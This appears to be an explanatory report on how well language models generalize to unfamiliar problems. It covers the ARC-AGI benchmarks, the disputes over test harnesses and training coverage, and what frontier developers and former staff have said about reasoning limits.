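Training raised scores by up to 14.6 points over the untrained models, a large gain given that the training contained no facts about the subjects of the questions. Some fine-tuned models also beat the larger models whose solutions they had learned from, so the gains did not come only from those models' knowledge. Training on deduction gave the best results for both models, but it beat training on induction by only about a point or less. On the detective stories, which call for abduction, training on deduction also worked better than training on abduction.

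The benefit was uneven. Accuracy improved in 50 of 64 comparisons on a test of choosing the most likely explanation, and in 41 of 64 on a test of formal logic in ordinary language. These results support Ruis and colleagues' finding that models reuse procedures across problems, but also show that the reuse depends heavily on the task.

### Why progress is fastest where answers can be checked

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability*, a short essay that Willison (2025) quoted in November, that the best predictor of how quickly models improve at a task is how well they can practise it. A model must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts efficiently, and each attempt must be scored automatically. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions, but business strategy meets none of them well, because its results take years and nobody can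 rerun the market.

For tasks that a model cannot practise, developers have to train it to imitate human examples or hope that skills carry over from other tasks. Karpathy thinks this makes progress "jagged", with models doing very well on some tasks and failing at others that people find easier. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports an example he gave in April 2026. He compared OpenAI's paid programming assistant, which could restructure a large code base in an hour, with its free voice mode, which failed simple questions. The voice mode ran on an older and weaker model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

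Karpathy also tied the argument to training data in a 2026 talk, which Dubach quotes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He said that models do well on things that "were part of the RL" and struggle outside the data distribution. On this view, automatic checks provide coverage cheaply because developers do not have to pay people to write solutions.

This fits the evidence on coverage well, with two qualifications. First, an automatic check is not enough, since every OMEGA problem had one and so did the Manufactoria puzzles on which ordinary RLVR failed. The model also needs some early successes or partial credit, and problems that reward a method likely to work elsewhere. Second, mathematics and programming have unusually large amounts of written explanation online and attract heavy investment, and progress in them is easier to measure. Any of these could account for part of their lead.

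The argument also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because most benchmarks are checkable by design and therefore easy to turn into training tasks. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that companies model their training environments on benchmarks. If they do, a rising score may show that developers have added one more kind of problem to the training distribution, which would be little evidence of how the model will handle the next kind. A better test would use tasks that are easy to check but that developers cannot anticipate in detail.

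## The ARC tests of unfamiliar tasks, 2019–2026

François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a test of this kind in 2019, long before the first reasoning models. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) consists of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule. A program can check an answer instantly, but studying the published puzzles does not reveal the rules of the hidden ones.

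Chollet published ARC together with a definition of intelligence, which *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes as a system's ability to acquire new skills efficiently and to solve problems it was neither designed nor trained for. If two players are equally good at Go, but one needed a few hundred practice games and the other needed millions, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense, because a developer can achieve one with enough practice data.

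ARC therefore gives the solver little to practise on, with about three worked examples for most puzzles. The puzzles require no language or facts, only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which children usually have before they are four. It includes the idea of an object, the difference between inside and outside, and small whole numbers. The comparison between people and machines is still uneven, because people have years of visual experience, while a language model usually receives the puzzle as rows of digits.

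### One puzzle worked through

The table shows a made-up puzzle in ARC's format. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, top row | 0 2 0 | 3 0 0 | 5 0 8 |
| Input, middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 | 0 7 0 |
| Input, bottom row | 1 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 6 0 0 |
| Output, top row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | ? |
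| Output, middle row | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | ? |
| Output, bottom row | 1 2 0 | 3 0 4 | ? |

The rule that fits both examples is that coloured cells fall until the edge or another cell stops them. The first example also fits a simpler rule, "move everything to the bottom row", because every coloured cell ends up there. The second example rules this out, because one of the 3s stops in the middle row, on top of the other. In the test, the falling rule gives 0 0 0 in the top row, 5 0 0 in the middle and 6 7 8 at the bottom. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right.

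People solve this easily because they know how objects fall. A model trained on a thousand puzzles about falling cells would also solve it easily, which is why every ARC puzzle is meant to follow a different logic.

### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules that take several steps to apply or depend on what a symbol means within the puzzle. People need about five minutes for a typical task, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

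ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and similarities to existing games. They also treated two of their games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

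The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a model completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions, therefore gets 25% of 6/15, or 10%. So a model with a low score may still have completed some levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

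The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the baseline as the performance of the second-best of ten players, and gives the best model's score as 0.37%. By April, ARC Prize was using the upper median of the players who completed each level, and the best model's score was 0.50%.

### Hidden tasks and human scores

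ARC Prize bases its official scores on tasks it does not publish. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could leak because the tasks pass through the companies' servers. It tests competition entries, which run offline, on a separate, fully private set. Hidden tasks can still resemble the public ones, so ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games and made the hidden ones harder, with different mechanics.

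ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of all three versions, but this does not mean that a typical person would. Two people took the private test of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. An ARC-AGI-3 game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. The 100% figure is therefore partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the tasks, though it does show that some people can solve each task without training.

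OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average tester scored about 48% on the efficiency measure. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human score, but the average tester should score somewhat below the baseline anyway, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level.

### How models came to solve the grid puzzles

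The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next four years but made little progress on ARC. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using each puzzle's examples before the network solves it.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 75% at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). ARC Prize attributes this jump to reasoning at test time. Chollet and colleagues compare a chain of thought to a program in ordinary language, which the model writes for one puzzle and can revise if the program doesn't fit the examples. The higher score at the higher cost is consistent with this explanation. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3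 Pro reached 75% for about 49 cents per task.

ARC-AGI-2 was at first much harder for the same kind of model. In spring 2025, o3-mini scored 3%. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24% with a small model that was trained on many artificial puzzles and then adjusted its weights during the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. The company Poetiq raised this to 54% with a harness that repeatedly generated, checked and revised answers, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The model was the same, so the additional 23 points came from a more thorough search. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.

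Chollet and colleagues offered a general explanation in January 2026, when much of this progress was still to come. They argue that reasoning models become reliable in a field when their pretraining covers it well and answers can be checked automatically. ARC puzzles always allow such a check, because a model can try its rule on the worked examples. But if coverage matters as much as they think, the high scores suggest that pretraining had come to cover ARC puzzles well, even though the puzzles were meant to be unfamiliar.

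### What went wrong in 160 games

GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where earlier models had done far worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The analysts wrote out the correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common patterns of error.

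Most often, a model identified what an action did but not its purpose. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way round and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the bucket and which applied the paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the picture.

The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. In the game ls20, the player has to find the right combination of keys. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 as reasoning that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle", and reports that it thought the object in the middle might be the ball. The model then spent its moves testing this mistaken idea. The example shows how training data can mislead a model on an unfamiliar problem.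 It is sensible to start by comparing a new game with old ones, as people also do, but GPT-5.5 kept the comparison after it stopped fitting.

The last pattern was completing a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. That level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

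When they failed, Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but moved on to others without acting on it.

The evidence has some weaknesses. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the scored runs, so the analysts prompted it to explain itself in separate runs. Interpreting such explanations also takes judgement. According to the analysis, Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement in the game ar25 by its fourth step. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), posted in June, reports instead that Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to get through the same level by brute force and never stated the rule. The two accounts may describe different runs.

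### Memory and the harness dispute

OpenAI raised a more serious objection in July. It pointed out that ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and the short notes it had written with them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures. In a level that took 136 actions, a model would have lost the record of its early experiments long before the end.

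This could account for some of the errors in the 160 runs. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to guess again what kind of game it is playing, which resembles GPT-5.5's shifting guesses from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. It fits Opus 4.7's mistakes less well, since Opus kept its false theories for too long.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, on the public games with a new harness that kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. It had the same weights in both tests, so the official score had understated what it could do. But 38.3% is well below the human baseline, so poor memory was not the only problem.

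ARC Prize kept the harness simple because one built around particular games can contain its designers' knowledge of them. In earlier experiments, researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a generally intelligent system should not need such help, any more than a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time does.

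OpenAI's changes are different because they contain nothing about ARC. Chollet accepted such settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The headline comparison was misleading because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from the easier public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the hidden games with ARC Prize's settings.

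### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Scores on the hidden games rose quickly even without those settings. The table gives results under ARC Prize's own standard conditions.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | None |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | It described the games as objects and systems, not pictures |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | OpenAI said the harness had held the score down |
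| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Stronger logical reasoning |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | It built compact symbolic models of each game |

ARC Prize staff inferred all of these explanations, except OpenAI's, from the models' moves and notes. The staff describe what the better models did differently, but not what in the models' training made them do it.

ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score comes from the "Standard" harness, in which the model must decide what to write in its notes for later moves. The higher score comes from the "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended.

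| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard score measures how well a model can learn a game when it has to record everything important itself. It is the better score for comparing companies' models because every model faces the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. This is closer to how people took the test, since they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

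With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, so most of the 37-point gap probably comes from lost memory rather than a failure to understand the games. Better memory also made the test cheaper. Some news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

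With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. But Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

Small systems that run without an internet connection remain far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games, with one graphics processor and nine hours of computing time. It argues that the main obstacle is perceiving the grid, not planning. ARC Prize had concluded from the Duke experiment that perception was not the limit for leading models. Both conclusions could be right, since large models may extract shapes from rows of digits where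 small ones cannot.

### New ability or a familiar format?

These scores could mean that models have learned to handle novelty, or that developers trained them on so many similar tasks that ARC's format has become familiar.

The most direct evidence of ARC material in training comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, it referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns these colours to those digits, but the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither colours nor ARC, so the model must have learned the colour code elsewhere. This does not show that it had seen the hidden tasks, since the public ones and many discussions of them are online. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether developers trained on ARC deliberately or how much this training raised the scores.

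A developer could easily train a model specifically for the ARC tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent new ARC puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The hidden tasks would still be new to the model, but similar to many it had practised. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either accidentally or deliberately. The 2025 competition winner openly used artificial puzzles, though its score of 24% shows that such training did not guarantee a high score for a small model.

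GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% on games that also require finding new rules, which seems to support the same reading. One might expect a higher score on the games if the model had solved ARC-AGI-2 through a general ability to find new rules. However, the games also test exploration and memory, and the harness restricted the model's memory, so the drop overstates how narrow its skill was.

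The best evidence that models were familiar with the kind of game in ARC-AGI-3 comes from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on games of a particular kind, but he could not see Anthropic's training data.

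Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result might be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. One would expect a broad but smaller gain if the improvement was partly general and partly specific to ARC-like games.

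The Decoder adds that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ARC Prize had already released three games and held a preview competition in the summer of 2025. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out after that and still scored below 1%, so access to the format was not enough to score well.

The evidence for a new ability is also substantial. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones, and a player has to discover the rules of each while playing. Even if Astra was familiar with the controls, it still had to work out which objects to push and what counted as winning. It kept notes on positions, rules and planned moves in a shorthand that it adapted to each game. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when it could remember its reasoning, and additional training on ARC-like tasks cannot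 explain that gain. OpenAI also cites a run in which the same model beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends, although the first Slay the Spire had been popular for years.

Models could still have practiced on thousands of invented grid games. Such practice could have taught them how to explore, test a theory and drop it when it fails. Practice on invented grammars similarly taught Lake and Baroni's network to handle new grammars, but not new kinds of task. The same limit may apply to Astra, since the new games it played still shared a grid, a few keys and a series of levels with a fixed goal. If so, models have learned to find unfamiliar rules within a familiar format, which is more than memorization but less than Chollet's definition requires.

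The results on Witness come closest to testing this account, but they cover an earlier model and only one other collection of puzzle games. A stronger test would compare the gains of Astra and its successors on ARC-AGI-3 with their gains on hidden tasks that have a different interface and a different kind of goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games are predictable and have definite endings, unlike most other problems, and it is considering tests of open-ended invention for the next version of its benchmark.

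## What frontier developers and their staff have said, 2023–2026

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was less cautious than ARC Prize. At a briefing for GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Critics often claim that the leading developers hold nearly the opposite view and admit that their models fail on problems unlike the training data.

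How much a statement counts depends on who makes it. Companies review their technical reports and model cards (short documents on a model's training, test results and limits) before publishing them, so these are the best evidence of what a company acknowledges. A paper by an employee is evidence of what its authors think. Leaders speak more loosely in interviews, and people who have left a company can be franker about it but no longer represent it. Nearly all these sources have something to gain, either from selling a finished model or from raising money for a different approach.

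### Limits that Google named and later dropped

Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, that language models "struggle with tasks requiring high-level reasoning abilities" despite impressive exam results. Its examples were causal understanding, logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning (working out what would follow if some fact were different). Google concluded that researchers needed harder tests to measure "true understanding", since the best models already scored near the maximum on many existing ones.

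In 2025, Google named the same three weaknesses for reasoning models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025) lists them under "Known Limitations", along with hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (22 July 2025) repeats the sentence. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published ten days later, omits it and lists only hallucinations and occasional slowness. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the same two limitations, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to that card. For *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google added a remark about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, but no limit on reasoning. These are seven of the 28 Gemini entries in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so the wording may differ in the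 others.

The sentence was a weak admission even before Google removed it. Google attributed the weaknesses to "foundation models" in general and wrote only that Gemini "may exhibit" them. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card reports scores on mathematics, science and programming, but it reports no test specifically of causal or counterfactual reasoning and does not mention unfamiliar problems. Google also gave no sign that it meant failures caused by gaps in the training data, and a model can fail at a complex deduction simply because errors accumulate.

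Google did not explain why it dropped the sentence. Deep Think may reason better, since it scored 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google also recommended Deep Think for scientific and mathematical discovery, and a warning about deduction would have fit poorly with that recommendation. The omission is therefore weak evidence that Google considered the problem solved.

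Google made a more specific admission in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card's assessment of dangerous capabilities, writing that the model can complete individual coding tasks but "lacks the independence to chain them" into a whole research project without human help. This resembles a failure of compositional generalization, although errors also have more time to accumulate in a long project. Google has a reason to report weaknesses in this kind of assessment, because a model that reaches the alert thresholds calls for extra precautions, but it has a reason to leave them out of the part of a card addressed to customers.

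### "LLMs can't jump"

News reports sometimes treat a paper by company researchers as an admission by the company. That happened with the Google DeepMind experiment on lines and cosine waves, although Yadlowsky and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to language. Apple's papers on school mathematics and puzzles are even weaker evidence of what frontier developers think, because Apple makes none of the leading models.

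In a 2026 position paper, "LLMs can't jump", Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction comes up with an explanation. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Zahavy holds that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He argues that they lack any mechanism for abduction and therefore cannot produce the axioms from which a new theory begins.

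Zahavy's main example is Einstein's equivalence principle. Someone in a closed lift cannot tell whether the pull towards the floor comes from gravity or from the lift accelerating upwards, and Einstein built a new theory of gravity on this idea. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached the idea by simulating the physical sensation in his mind, which language models cannot do. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he suggests combining language models with world models that respond to actions as a possible remedy. Such a system could experiment with situations that never occurred.

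Zahavy's claim concerns the most extreme form of OOD reasoning, in which the new explanation has no precedent in any text. Very few physicists have made such a jump either, so even if he is right, a model might still handle an unfamiliar puzzle well. He also rates language models' ordinary reasoning more highly than some of the evidence warrants. Google's model cards still listed complex deduction as a weakness in 2025, and the reasoning models that Jin and colleagues tested were bad at inferring invented chess rules, an inductive task.

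Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, object to the emphasis on physical sensation. In 1900, Max Planck solved a puzzle about the radiation of hot objects by assuming that energy comes in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. He did so without needing to imagine any bodily experience. Balani and Panda suggest that LLMs instead lack a physical penalty for being wrong that is high enough to force a system to revise its beliefs. By their analysis, a transformer with fixed weights has no such penalty at any size, though whether discovery depends on one is a separate question.

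*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of Zahavy's claim. It divides a jump into four steps and covers the first two, in which a model has to give up its usual answer when the stated constraints exclude it, then find one that fits. In a simple case, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16. If the next number has to be less than 16, they need another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. The study's 259 problems are more abstract, but several of the 14 models solved such problems correctly. GPT-4 had often failed at something similar in 2023, when Wu and colleagues changed one rule of a familiar task. However, the 2026 study gave the models the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself what a new theory should satisfy, so that part of Zahavy's claim remains open.

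Zahavy works for Google, which sells language models, so he has little commercial reason to write that they cannot make discoveries alone. He probably means it, but it is his position and not Google's.

### Sutskever's two students

In a November 2025 podcast interview, Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," and called this a "very fundamental" problem. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had no product at the time.

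Sutskever was puzzled that models do well on hard tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary work. A programming assistant may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He offered two explanations. The "more whimsical" one is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other is that companies choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, so models improve at what the benchmarks measure but generalize too poorly to improve at other work. He introduced his account of what companies do with "From what I hear", so it was partly second-hand.

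Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme case of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

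Some experiments fit this comparison. In the OMEGA study, models improved a lot on the skills they practised but much less at combining them. But Cao and colleagues found that practice on symbolic logic improved answers to questions in ordinary language, so the benefits of narrow practice can spread. The comparison also leaves out what the second student learned before those 100 hours. When Patel asked about this, Sutskever replied that such students have the "it" factor, but that doesn't explain the difference.

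Much of the interview is about sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution could explain this by having given people excellent vision and motor control, but Sutskever doubts that it prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He infers that people have a better way of learning, not just better starting knowledge. The inference is plausible but uncertain, since people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

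A system could need enormous amounts of training and still handle unfamiliar problems well afterwards, so poor sample efficiency is distinct from poor OOD reasoning. Sutskever came closest to the coverage explanation when he asked whether a model makes mistakes where the pretraining data happen to offer less support, though he admitted that "support" was a loose term.

Sutskever did not think the weakness was permanent. He argued that people prove better generalization is possible, and said he had ideas about how to achieve it that he would not discuss. He also doubted that making models 100 times larger would transform everything. These opinions suit SSI, which could hardly outspend its rivals, so its prospects depend on new ideas mattering more than scale. SSI had raised $3 billion, which Sutskever argued paid for enough computing power to prove its ideas. When Patel cited public estimates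 that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, Sutskever replied that what matters is how a company uses its computing power, and that larger companies divide theirs among many projects.

### Two researchers who left OpenAI

Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI, discussed the company's models' weaknesses on a podcast in 2026, shortly after leaving. He complained that there "isn't a very good mechanism for a model to update its beliefs" after a failure, as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He said he would not call a system AGI until it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

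The Decoder connects this with Apple's puzzle results, but Tworek's complaint is about learning after deployment. A model with that limitation can still reason well about an unfamiliar problem, because it can keep what it discovers in its prompt or notes. Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games this way. Tworek's view also matches his new career, since he left OpenAI to work on the problem he describes.

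Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, thinks that language models generalize poorly and perform inconsistently even in programming because existing datasets barely represent most economically important skills. He argues that automatic checks will not easily fill the gap because most work depends heavily on context. Even if developers record an expert doing a job well, they cannot easily tell whether a different approach would have worked better or worse.

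Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting targeted data, and he has started selling some himself. One of his first products covers complex bioinformatics analyses, where The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time. Ho has a financial interest in the view that models need more data, but he also knows the difficulty first-hand from working on bioinformatics at OpenAI.

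Ho and Sutskever agree that models generalize poorly, but Ho wants to add data for the missing skills, while Sutskever sees the habit of adding one kind of training task after another as part of the problem. In the experiments with known training data, a few well-chosen examples often repaired the failure. This supports Ho's approach where developers can identify a gap in advance, but less so for problems that nobody foresaw.

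### Where "jagged intelligence" comes from

Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. "Some things work extremely well (by human standards) while some things fail catastrophically," he wrote on social media, as quoted in a 2026 Indian Express article. He added that it is not always obvious in advance which will happen. He thought that in people, by contrast, many abilities are closely correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

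The article illustrates the idea with a question from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. He told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. A few months earlier, systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The term "jagged" describes this pattern without explaining it. The chatbots may have made the mistake because their training data contained a lot of advice to walk short distances and little about moving cars, or they may have missed a detail in the question, as people sometimes do with trick questions. Karpathy offered an explanation only later, arguing that models do well on the kinds of tasks they were trained on and struggle outside the data distribution. Someone who calls AI "jagged" therefore does not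 necessarily accept that unfamiliarity is the cause.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher who does not work for any of these developers, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that a model pretrained on the public web still struggles to imitate some writing styles that many editors could manage. To improve a model at one task, developers may have to gather and clean data for it, or build simulated environments where the model can practise. People generalize to a much wider range of tasks from far less material. Ng nevertheless expects this piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress. His diagnosis also fits the "data-centric" approach to AI that he recommends.

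Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks that recent models are becoming more specialized, improving at programming and mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He is only about 40% confident in this, The Decoder reports.

### Developers who think the gap is closing

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* counts against the claim that frontier developers acknowledge out-of-distribution (OOD) reasoning failures. In it, OpenAI calls Astra the most intelligent model in the world and reports near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI also says Astra has helped solve long-standing open mathematics problems, and it includes a testimonial that praises Astra for exploring unfamiliar environments and solving problems there efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test how players cope with such environments,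 so OpenAI was in effect claiming success at OOD reasoning.

The announcement is also an advertisement. OpenAI cited the 99.9% that Astra scored with a harness suited to its memory, rather than the 62.7% it scored with the standard harness. According to R&D World, ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score would not show how the model copes with problems less orderly than these games.

Astra's efficiency is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's argument. The model needed about half as many actions as the human baseline on hidden games it had never played. If models always needed far more experience than people to learn something new, Astra should have needed more actions. Sutskever could fairly answer that Astra first went through a vast amount of training, possibly on similar games, while the human players had no special preparation. But his claim would then be about how much training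 a model needs, and would leave open how well a trained model can deal with something new.

When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman said, "I think it might be about this model," and left users to decide whether it met the definition. His remark is less informative than it sounds, because people define AGI in many ways. Tworek's condition is that a system can get itself unstuck, while Patel recalls OpenAI's own definition as roughly the ability to do every job a person can. A system could satisfy some definitions and still fail on many unfamiliar problems. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to encourage talk of AGI, because it was planning to list its shares and faced cheaper Chinese competitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out.

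In February 2026, Dario Amodei repeated his more general claim that scale matters far more than clever new methods. If he is right, poor generalization should diminish as training expands, without the undisclosed principle that Sutskever hopes to find. Current models may still generalize less well than people. Amodei and Sutskever each favour the strategy that their own company is best placed to pursue, so their confidence should count for little without evidence from models.

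Sutskever and Tworek spoke months before Astra came out, and Ho's example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far worse than Astra on ARC-AGI-3 under the same conditions. Their criticisms may still apply to newer models, but the quotations alone don't show that they do.

### Is "acknowledged by frontier labs" accurate?

The last column of the table shows how few of the statements are specifically about OOD reasoning.

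| Speaker | Position at the time | Date | Claim | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Company document | December 2023 | Language models "struggle" with causal understanding, logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning | Reasoning in general |
| Google | Company document | May and July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 models "may exhibit" limits in the same three areas | Reasoning in general |
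| OpenAI | Company document | September 2026 | Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 | OOD reasoning, with a claim of success |
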